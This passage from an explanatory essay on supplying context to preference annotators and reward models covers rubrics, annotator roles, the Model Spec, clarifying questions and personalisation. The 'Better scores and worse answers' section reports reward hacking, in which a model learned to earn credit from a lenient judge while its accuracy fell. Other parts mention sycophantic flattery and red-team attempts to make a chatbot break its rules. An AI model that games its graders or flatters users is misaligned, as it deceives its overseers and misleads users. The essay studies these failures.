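|T(c) − E(g)| ≤ |T(c) − E(c)| + |E(c) − E(g)|

The first term on the right is the error the reward model would make if it were given the real context. The second is how much the wrong context changes its output.

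Suppose the short email is really worth 2 points more to the director, and the reward model estimates the difference at 1.5 for the director and −1.5 for the colleague. If the system correctly guesses that the email is for the director, the error is 0.5. If it guesses the colleague, the second term adds 3, for a total error of 3.5. A wrong guess adds no error if the reward model would have judged the two answers the same way in both contexts.

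A more detailed context makes answers easier to judge, but the context itself is harder to find. With no context, the reward model has to judge answers from the request alone. If the context gives the preferred answer word for word, judging is trivial, but finding the context is as hard as writing the answer. Pitis and colleagues suspect there is a useful middle ground, because one piece of context can settle many comparisons. They suggest that developers might do better to pay annotators to specify context than to have them rank more answers to ambiguous requests.

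The inequality holds whatever the numbers are, so it can't show that asking for feedback on a stated scenario would save money. This approach would help only if reward models are accurate once they have the context, which the researchers tested.

### How well models used the context

Pitis and colleagues built a dataset called Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR). Each request comes with two answers and two contexts, and the preferred answer is different in each context. For example, someone asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student writing for a nutrition class needs the answer about vitamins and history, while a student entering a business competition needs the one about sales.

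One version of the dataset describes such scenarios, and another states only a criterion, such as considering the economic impact. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote the whole dataset. The researchers designed the examples so that the right choice would be easy for anyone who had read the context. People who checked 100 examples of each version agreed with the labels at least 95 percent of the time.

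The researchers then used about 34,000 examples from RPR and another dataset to train a reward model based on Mistral 7B, a small open model. The table shows how often several models chose the correct answer when they had the context. Without it, they all scored between 50 and 52 percent. Multifaceted Bench is a separate dataset that uses standing instructions to the assistant as the context.

| Model | RPR, criteria | RPR, scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
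|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, before RPR training | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Mistral reward model, after RPR training | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

Every model did better when the context named the criterion than when the model had to infer it from a described situation. The trained model's RPR scores overstate how well it uses context in general, because it was trained on examples made the same way. Its improvement of about 11 points on Multifaceted Bench is better evidence that it learned this general skill.

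The other models sometimes largely ignored the context. In one test, Pitis and colleagues took comparisons that visitors to Chatbot Arena had judged and told the models to give poor answers higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction should have disagreed with the visitors most of the time. The untrained Mistral reward model still agreed with them 65 percent of the time, down from 78 percent without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo agreed 39 percent of the time. The trained Mistral model agreed 52 percent of the time, so RPR training only partly solved the problem.

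Context also helped much less with real people's preferences. Nobody knows what the Chatbot Arena visitors wanted, so GPT-4 made up a plausible context for each of 1,000 comparisons. This raised the trained model's agreement with the visitors from 77.2 to only 78.1 percent, perhaps because the invented contexts were wrong or because most of these choices didn't depend on context. Agreement reached 90.9 percent when GPT-4 was shown the visitor's choice before writing the context, but those contexts could have revealed the choice.

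One description of a person may be useful for many requests. The researchers generated five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each person would. The trained model predicted 53 percent of the choices without a profile and 80 percent with one. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from the person's earlier choices, the trained model predicted 64 percent after two choices and 76 percent after 32. But five invented people whose choices all come from one AI model are probably more predictable than real users.

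These scores are for models from 2024 and earlier. Newer AI judges can respond strongly to a description of the user. Those used by Itzhak and colleagues in 2026 reversed their preference between two models when the description changed from a beginner to an advanced programmer. This doesn't show that the judges use every relevant detail, or that they apply those details as the user would.

### One rule at a time

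Raters given a scenario know who an answer is for but still have to work out what that person needs. Developers can also ask narrower questions, as DeepMind researchers did in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). They wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a chatbot that answered factual questions with the help of web searches, and had annotators judge separately whether it followed each one. One rule was "Do not offer financial advice".

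Sparrow's developers showed each annotator one rule and asked them to talk the chatbot into breaking it. The annotator then reported whether the chatbot had broken the rule. Other raters chose the best of several replies, and the developers trained Sparrow on both kinds of judgement. When annotators tried to make the finished chatbot break a rule, they succeeded in 8 percent of conversations.

To find out whether specific rules help, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations with an earlier version of the chatbot. In about half of them, annotators tried to make it break a specific rule. In the rest, they tried to make it break a general rule against harmful statements. Two raters judged each conversation against each rule. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.37 on whether the chatbot had broken the general rule and 0.53 on whether it had broken any of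 the specific harm rules.

The difference is probably real, since the 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap (0.29 to 0.46 and 0.47 to 0.59). Raters still disagreed fairly often about specific rules. The researchers say some requirements of good behaviour are ambiguous, and raters often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether the evidence supported a statement.

Specific rules also made annotators look for problems they would otherwise have missed. Those testing the general rule seldom got the chatbot to give financial advice, even though their instructions listed this as an example of harm.

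Judging one rule at a time still depends on a scenario, because someone has to know the intended use to decide which rules belong on the list. Sparrow's rules had to make sense on their own, so that annotators could apply each one quickly without further explanation. Its rule against medical advice might suit a chatbot for the general public but not one that a hospital provides for its physicians.

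### A rubric for each request

A rubric can include the needs of a particular user. Its author gives each criterion a number of points, and a judge decides which criteria an answer meets. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this formula for the score:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Here w is the number of points for a criterion, and s is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The next table applies the formula to the two migraine summaries, with one rubric for the physician and another for the patient.

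| Reader | Criterion | Points | Plain version | Technical version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Gives the size of the drug's own effect and the precision of the estimate | 5 | No | Yes |
| | Gives the rate of constipation in both groups | 3 | No | Yes |
| | Says that people with heart disease did not take part | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| | **Score** | | **0.2** | **1.0** |
| Patient | Uses no unexplained technical terms | 5 | Yes | No |
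| | Advises people with heart disease to ask a doctor | 3 | Yes | No |
| | Says that people with heart disease did not take part | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| | **Score** | | **1.0** | **0.2** |

A rater with no medical training could fill in the top half of the table, because the expert's judgement has already gone into writing the criteria and choosing the points.

HealthBench, a medical test published in 2025, works this way. It has 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians, according to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The rubrics cover qualities such as factual accuracy, safety and communication.

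Developers have also begun to train models with rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used criteria for individual requests to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, according to *MetaRubric* (2026). An AI judge scores each answer against a rubric, and this score replaces the reward model's. A developer can then see why an answer scored well, which a reward model's single number doesn't show.

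### Better scores and worse answers

An assistant can learn to satisfy a rubric without serving the user. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that often misapplied the criteria, judged the answers in some training runs, and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B judged them in others. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the judges' decisions.

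As training went on, the weaker judge increasingly credited the model with meeting criteria it hadn't met. In the medical run, the panel unanimously rejected 39 percent of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65 percent by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

The most common mistake, in about a third of cases, was giving credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer satisfied only some of them. In the table above, a judge would make this mistake if it gave the plain version credit for the first criterion because a reader can work out the size of the effect, even though the precision is missing.

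The stronger judge solved only part of the problem. The panel compared answers from the original model with answers from the model that had received medical training with the stronger judge. It preferred the trained model on 86 percent of the requests when using the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78 percent when judging without them. Training had raised the answers' scores for completeness by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, but lowered them by 0.9 points for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

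The likely reason is that about 90 percent of the rubric points were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only about 9 percent were for being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. HealthBench's physicians put more weight on correctness and on things to avoid, but these still made up only 22.5 percent of its points.

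The panel had no stated user when it judged without a rubric, so it may simply have preferred short answers, whereas a physician might well prefer the longer ones. But hardly any user would be better off with less accurate answers. The size of the effect is less certain, because all the judges were AI models and the researchers ran each training set-up only once.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalise specific faults, giving different kinds of criteria different weights, or updating rubrics during training. Other papers explore similar ideas. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. According to *RubricArmor*, *Rubric Dropout* leaves out some criteria at random at every step, so that the assistant never trains on the same rubric twice. *MetaRubric* changes the rubric during training in response to the assistant's answers.

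Leaving out criteria at random may make a rubric harder to exploit, but it can't add a need its author never thought of. To find such needs, a developer could regularly ask the intended users (physicians and patients, for the migraine summaries) to compare finished answers without looking at the rubric.

### Tests written by people who know the setting

Intended users can also write the tests. *Context and Participation in Machine Learning* (Suresh, 2023), a doctoral thesis, describes Kaleidoscope, a tool Suresh and her colleagues built for people who know a setting well but may not know how to program. They tried it on content moderation, the removal of comments that break a community's rules. The online forum Reddit has over two million communities, and the same comment may be a joke in one and an insult in another.

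A person using Kaleidoscope starts with a few comments from their own community, such as insults aimed at moderators. The tool finds other comments with similar meanings, and the person adds those that belong. They then state what an AI moderator should do with the whole set, and Kaleidoscope reports how often the AI does so. They can also test whether adding a phrase to each comment changes the result.

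Thirteen Reddit users, including three moderators, used Kaleidoscope to test two publicly available moderation models. Each participant saw comments from a community they knew. They took 3 to 12 minutes to build a set of comments, and the average set contained 122. They often worked out what they wanted by looking at examples. One participant started a set on racism, then split it to separate openly offensive comments from long arguments that disguised the same views.

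The same model could look useful or useless depending on the community. One participant found that a model flagged 98 percent of personal attacks but only 8 percent of comments about piracy. He doubted it would suit a film community, where piracy was a concern, but thought it might help in another community he moderated, where most removed comments were insults. Another moderator was pleased with a model that caught just under two-thirds of comments accusing people of making up their stories, because human moderators were missing so many.

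Participants also found faults that an overall accuracy score could have hidden. When one participant added "Yes, I'm gay" to a set of harmless comments, the average probability of removal rose by 26 percent for one model and 52 percent for the other.

Suresh observed people using the tool but did not measure whether they then chose better models. The models also performed only one task, so participants always knew what kind of task they were judging. Someone testing a general assistant could write similar tests for their own workplace, but these would cover only a small part of what the assistant does.

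### Too many scenarios to label

Ten kinds of user, ten purposes and ten settings make 1,000 combinations. Combining these with the 53 kinds of task in OpenAI's study of new ChatGPT accounts gives 53,000 scenarios. A dataset the size of the one used to train InstructGPT's reward model, about 33,000 requests, would leave many of them unlabeled.

But developers don't need to label every combination, because many scenarios would lead to the same choice and some requests, such as sums, need no scenario. A reward model that reads descriptions can also apply what it learns from one scenario to another, as the trained Mistral model did on Multifaceted Bench.

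More specific labels can also be more informative. Glaese and colleagues trained one classifier to predict violations of each rule and another to predict only whether a conversation was unsafe. They tested how well each could detect whether the chatbot had broken any rule, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The general classifier scored 0.77. The rule-by-rule classifier scored 0.85, and 0.81 with half the training data. However, the researchers expected their method to need more work before it could handle hundreds or thousands of rules, and they asked each rater to judge at most five rules per conversation.

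### Choosing and weighting scenarios

Someone has to decide which scenarios to include and how much each one counts. The moderation model that caught 98 percent of personal attacks and 8 percent of piracy comments scores 53 percent if the two count equally, but 89 percent if personal attacks make up nine-tenths of the test. A developer could therefore make the model look good or bad by changing the mix of scenarios, even if every judgement stayed the same.

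Pooled labels have the same problem, but it is harder to see. In the 60/40 example of short and long answers, the mix of raters set the weights without anyone choosing them. If the developer stores the scenario with each label, it can report results by scenario or change the weights later without collecting new labels. Glaese and colleagues consider this a key practical advantage of their separate rules. Storing the scenario doesn't settle who should choose the weights, which the next section discusses.

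### Unrealistic scenarios and new uses

A made-up scenario may describe someone who would never send the request. The made-up follow-up answers in *Contextualized Evaluations* had this weakness, which may explain why made-up contexts helped so little on Chatbot Arena.

A Singapore government team had a similar problem with a separate tool, also named Kaleidoscope. *Project Kaleidoscope* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool generates questions from fictional users of a particular application, then scores the answers against a rubric for that application. An AI judge's scores count only if they match human labels well enough. In a three-week pilot, eight people tested four applications, including one for human resources and one for procurement.

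The tool at first split its questions evenly between typical and unusual ones, and between those the application's documents could answer and those they couldn't. The testers said too many of these were questions people were unlikely to ask. The team changed the default to 70 percent typical questions that the documents could answer, and added control over how brief or detailed the questions were. The testers' experience with the applications therefore improved the scenarios, but the pilot was too small to show whether the new mix matched real use.

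Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by taking scenarios from real requests and asking users what they were trying to do. But real data can also lack the needed examples. One of Suresh's participants wanted to collect positive discussions of LGBT topics from a humour community but kept finding negative comments because positive ones were rare. In such cases, someone would have to write examples or look for them elsewhere.

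Even a realistic list of scenarios will miss new uses. When Glaese and colleagues asked annotators to look for harm in general, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a kind of harm that none of the specific rules covered. These annotators were deliberately trying to provoke harmful responses, so the rate in ordinary use could be different. The researchers suggest keeping a general rule against harm to discover what the specific rules miss. A developer could likewise keep asking some users an open question about what they needed, and write a new scenario when the same unfamiliar answer keeps coming up.

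## Other ways to supply the missing standard

A stated scenario tells raters who an answer is for, but it doesn't settle whose opinion of the answer should count. When a rater and the developer disagree, the developer has to decide whether to correct the rater or change the assistant. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that this decision depends on what role the raters have, and that developers rarely say which role they intend.

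### Three roles for annotators

Annotators can extend the developer's judgement to cases it has no time to decide itself. They can provide evidence about facts, such as whether a dose is correct, or about what a community believes. Or they can exercise authority by deciding on the public's behalf how the system should behave.

Suppose a best man asks an assistant for a joke about the groom's Catholic upbringing, and it writes one about confession. The developer shows the joke to ten raters, and three object to it.

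| Role | Question for raters | Who should rate | What to do with the 7–3 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does this joke fit company policy? | People who usually agree with the developer | Treat the three as mistaken, or overrule the seven if the developer disagrees with them |
| Evidence about a community | Would most people find this joke offensive? | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Keep the split, since a divided community is what the developer wanted to know about |
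| Authority | Should the assistant be able to write this joke? | A random or representative sample of the public | Accept the result of a fair vote, even if the developer dislikes it |

Majority rule is only a starting point for the last row. Coyne notes that a fair procedure might give extra weight to a minority, which here could be the Catholics.

Questions of fact call for another group of raters. To find out whether a dose is correct, the developer should ask pharmacists. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so a majority vote makes sense. If three pharmacists are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time.

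The raters' role also determines whether inter-rater agreement is a useful check. Raters should agree if they are all trying to predict the developer's view or establish a fact. But if they represent a divided public, disagreement is expected, and a developer that removes the dissenters discards opinions it was trying to measure.

OpenAI's researchers openly used annotators as an extension of themselves. They wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by how often the applicants agreed with them. But some of their instructions only asked annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator could reasonably wonder whether to judge this by OpenAI's standard, their own or the public's. Coyne calls the resulting mixture of labels fragmentation and suggests that it may partly explain why agreement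 is often low. He has no experiment to support this, and he calls for research on how instructions affect annotators.

He also warns about developers who claim that raters play one role while using them in another. A company might claim that representative raters decided what its assistant may say, even though it trained those raters on its own examples and dropped those who disagreed. The public would then seem to share responsibility for decisions the company made itself.

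### Splitting a judgement into dimensions

Coyne mainly proposes dividing annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions and way of combining labels. He would have experts or other informed people judge factual accuracy, and would consult community standards about offensiveness. The public would decide whether an assistant should take sides on political controversies. The developer would mostly decide style, because it has a reputation to protect and, he argues, something like a property right in its product's style.

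Some evidence supports separate judgements. In *Safe RLHF*, for example, crowdworkers agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. But separate judgements work less well when the value of one quality depends on another.

Suppose a patient asks whether she can take a new migraine drug with her blood pressure tablets. Pharmacists judge whether each reply is correct, and other annotators judge its tone. The developer prefers a confident tone, so it combines the two like this:

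score = 3A + T

A is 1 if the reply is correct, and T is 1 if it sounds confident; otherwise each is 0. This formula gives a confident wrong answer a higher score than a hesitant one, although the hesitant answer is safer because the patient is more likely to check it with a pharmacist.

Changing the weights doesn't help. As long as confidence earns points, it earns them for wrong answers too, and if it loses points, it also loses them for correct answers. The developer needs a term for the combination:

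score = 3A − T + 2AT

| Reply | Separate scores added | With the combined term |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 4 | 4 |
| Correct and hesitant | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong and hesitant | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and confident | 1 | −1 |

Neither group of raters can supply the number 2 in the new formula, because neither considered both accuracy and tone. The developer could show the pharmacists' verdict on accuracy to the people judging tone, but then the dimensions would no longer be separate. Coyne acknowledges that he hasn't solved conflicts between dimensions. He points out that any single reward score already contains hidden weights, and that one can ask which of the three roles should settle a conflict.

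People can also agree about an answer overall while disagreeing about its parts. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), 50 people and an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored AI behaviour in 50 scenarios. The human and AI scores correlated strongly (0.84), but the criteria chosen to justify a failing grade overlapped by only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers suggest that the criteria may have been ambiguous or the interface unclear. If people differ from each other in the same way, a developer who splits a judgement into parts may find disagreements that the overall score hid.

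### Three remedies and the problems they address

Pharmacists and the public can divide the work and still not know why the patient is asking. Developers can address this by writing a default, asking the user, or learning from the user's past behaviour.

| Problem | Published specification | Clarifying question | Personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing purpose | Provides a default | Gets it from the user | Guesses it from the user's history |
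| Labels pooled from different uses | Gives all raters one standard | Puts the purpose on record | Separates users, but not one user's different purposes |
| Unsettled preference | Replaces it with a rule | May prompt the user to think | Can help if the system first helps users reflect |
| Answer the rater can't check | Little help | Little help | Little help |

### Publishing the intended behaviour

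OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes hard rules, which nobody can override, from defaults, which are the company's "best guess" at what people want when they haven't said. Users can change defaults about tone or length indirectly, for instance by writing casually, but they have to ask explicitly to change defaults about truthfulness and objectivity. A rater who judges an answer against the Model Spec extends OpenAI's judgement to that answer, and has less need to guess what that judgement is.

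OpenAI reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI considers faithfulness to intent the foundation and wants models to understand what people intend instead of following their words literally.

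According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI also removed most of the detailed style guidance from the new version because it thinks the right style depends on each user's language, culture and preferences, and that the user's comments and context are the evidence for those preferences. Coyne's approach, by contrast, leaves style mainly to the developer. An annotator choosing between the short and the detailed email about the furniture delivery can no longer expect much guidance on length from the Model Spec, and still doesn't know who will read the email.

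OpenAI now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant" to reflect its broader range of uses, according to a release note copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

Anthropic publishes a comparable document, a constitution for its Claude models. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the constitution emphasises character and virtue, while the Model Spec remains a set of principles and rules for action. He thinks the October revision, if anything, widened this contrast. Raters can probably apply rules more easily, but a description of good character may help them more in cases no rule covers.

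The most detailed figures on how well models follow the Model Spec come from OpenAI itself. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports how models did on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the version then in force. In one conversation, a user asks for three haiku to choose from, but the developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, so the model should write one.

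GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, graded each reply five times on a seven-point scale. The researchers counted a reply as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. Guo and Wolfe caution against reading much into the absolute scores, because they didn't weight the cases by importance or frequency. There were also fewer than three conversations per clause.

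Along with the Model Spec, the grader received a short rubric for each conversation explaining what compliance meant in that case. Researchers reviewed every rubric by hand. They write that the Model Spec should be enough in theory, but that the rubrics made the grading more accurate in practice. So people still had to work out what a general rule required in each case.

AI judges without that help often interpret the rules differently. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three of them check 5,000 replies against OpenAI's document. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5 percent and OpenAI's o3 in 35.5 percent. Their agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance. The paper attributes most disagreements to different readings of the principles rather than to oversight. The judges differed, for example, over whether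 a reply that deliberately gives only part of the information breaks the rule about being factual. The study was a stress test, so judges might agree more about everyday requests.

Flattery seems especially hard for AI judges. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people using a written requirement agreed 90 percent of the time on whether a reply's praise was excessive. Three AI judges agreed with the people much less often. The comparison covered only 20 replies, but leaving this check to an AI would be risky, because excessive flattery forced OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. AI judges may also be biased towards their makers. *SpecEval* (2025) found that two AI judges gave their own answers slightly higher scores under their own company's specification.

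A specification can also go out of date. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four revisions of the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and the October revision brings the total to five. A preference label based on the old style guidance may not fit the new version, so developers would need to store the spec version with each label, as they would store a scenario.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about the content of its Model Spec. They largely agreed with it, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they didn't. OpenAI staff approve the final text and were free to ignore the results, so the survey is better described as evidence about what people want than as an example of Coyne's authority role.

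A rater couldn't learn what a particular user needs from even a perfect specification. OpenAI writes that the model "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use", and gives this as one reason for having written policies.

### Asking the user first

An assistant that doesn't know who will read an email can ask. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) gives a formal definition of when there is something to ask about. Let A(q) be the set of valid answers to a request q. The request is ambiguous if this set has more than one member:

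|A(q)| > 1

A set of user preferences P resolves the ambiguity if q and P together leave exactly one answer. "Shorten this email" allows both versions of the furniture email, and adding "it's for my director" leaves only the short one. P includes only what the user cares about, and the assistant can make any reasonable assumption about the rest. If the user doesn't mind whether the email opens with "Hi" or "Dear", the assistant shouldn't ask. But the assistant doesn't know in advance what the user cares about. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) makes the related point that a request that is ambiguous to one person may be perfectly clear to another.

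Clarifying questions also improve the feedback, because the user's answers add their purpose to the conversation, where it is available to both annotators and the reward model.

But assistants don't often ask clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise an ambiguous question to some extent when tested on it, but in normal use they tend to give a single best guess. Retrieved documents made their answers more accurate but made them less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. The paper recommends rewarding models during training for asking clarifying questions. Ratings from real users may discourage these questions instead, since Meta found that people seldom gave a thumbs-up to an early one.

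A model that asked about everything would be tiresome. In the earlier example, short answers were worth 0.60 on average and long answers 0.94. If answering a question lowers the value to each user by c, asking first and then giving everyone the answer they want is worth 1 − c. This is better than always giving the long answer only if c is below 0.06, but it is better than always giving the short one if c is below 0.40. A question is therefore most useful when no default suits nearly everyone, or when a wrong guess would do serious damage. For example, an earlier version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files.

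*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes how to train a model to decide whether to ask a clarifying question and what to ask. In its example, a question has different answers for two years, and a standard model wrongly combines them. The trained model asks which year the user means. One part of the training reward scores the decision whether to ask, and another scores each question on how well it recovers the missing fact.

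The user in this training is simulated and already knows the true intent. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* also uses simulated users, whose preferences the researchers defined. Real users are less cooperative, and may not even know which year they need. Success with simulated users is good evidence that a model can learn to find a missing fact, but weak evidence that people will be willing or able to answer its questions.

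An assistant can also state its assumption and carry on. Infobae reports an example from the October Model Spec in which a model comparing job offers may rely on a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided it makes this visible so the user can correct it. This takes the user less effort than answering a question, but the user has to notice the assumption. Someone still has to judge when a question is worth the interruption. An annotator who sees only the first reply can't tell whether the question led to a better answer.

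### Learning what each user wants

A system that stores people's choices doesn't have to ask them each time. A developer can give the reward model information about whose labels it is predicting, instead of training one model on everyone's labels. *EpiPersona* (2026) describes two ways to do this. One adds a component that predicts a group's preferences from a few of its past choices. The other compresses a person's history of choices into a set of numbers that the reward model takes as input.

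*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) explains that one shared assistant can write several answers, and a user's personal reward model can pick the one that user would probably like best. The developer therefore doesn't need to train a separate assistant for every user.

Personalisation can also help people who haven't yet decided what they want. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), a language model talked users through examples of an AI agent's behaviour so that they could criticise it and work out their preferences. A second language model then read the conversation and judged new examples on the user's behalf. In studies with 30 participants, its judgements were 9 to 12 percent more accurate than those of a similar method without the reflective conversation.

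That is encouraging, but 30 people is a small sample. The conversation may also have shaped the preferences it was meant to uncover, and it takes users much more effort than giving a thumbs-up.

Other results suggest that personal preferences are hard to predict. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of answers that are equally good in general but differ in how well they fit a particular user's needs, and reports that current models struggle. Chen and colleagues also had difficulty predicting the preferences of the PRISM participants.

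Developers can personalise for groups when they know too little about individuals. Coyne describes jury learning, a 2022 method that models each annotator separately and lets the system's user choose which groups decide and in what proportions. A forum for new parents could give parents most of the seats on the jury. But somebody has to choose the jury, and Coyne treats this as a question of authority, because data cannot show who ought to decide.

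Even a perfect record of someone's choices can mislead a system if the person uses the system for different things. The woman who sent the furniture email wanted the short version for her director and the detailed one for her colleague. If 60 percent of her emails go to the director, a profile that records only her choices will favour short emails and be wrong about the other 40 percent. This is the same problem as pooled labels, but within a single user. To avoid it, the profile would have to record who each email was for, or the assistant would have to ask.

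A system that learns what people like may also learn to tell them what they want to hear. According to Infobae, the October Model Spec allows users to explicitly ask the model to argue from a particular point of view, but the model should not adopt one just because it predicts the user would like to hear it. The developer therefore has to decide which preferences an assistant may learn from behaviour and which ones users have to state.
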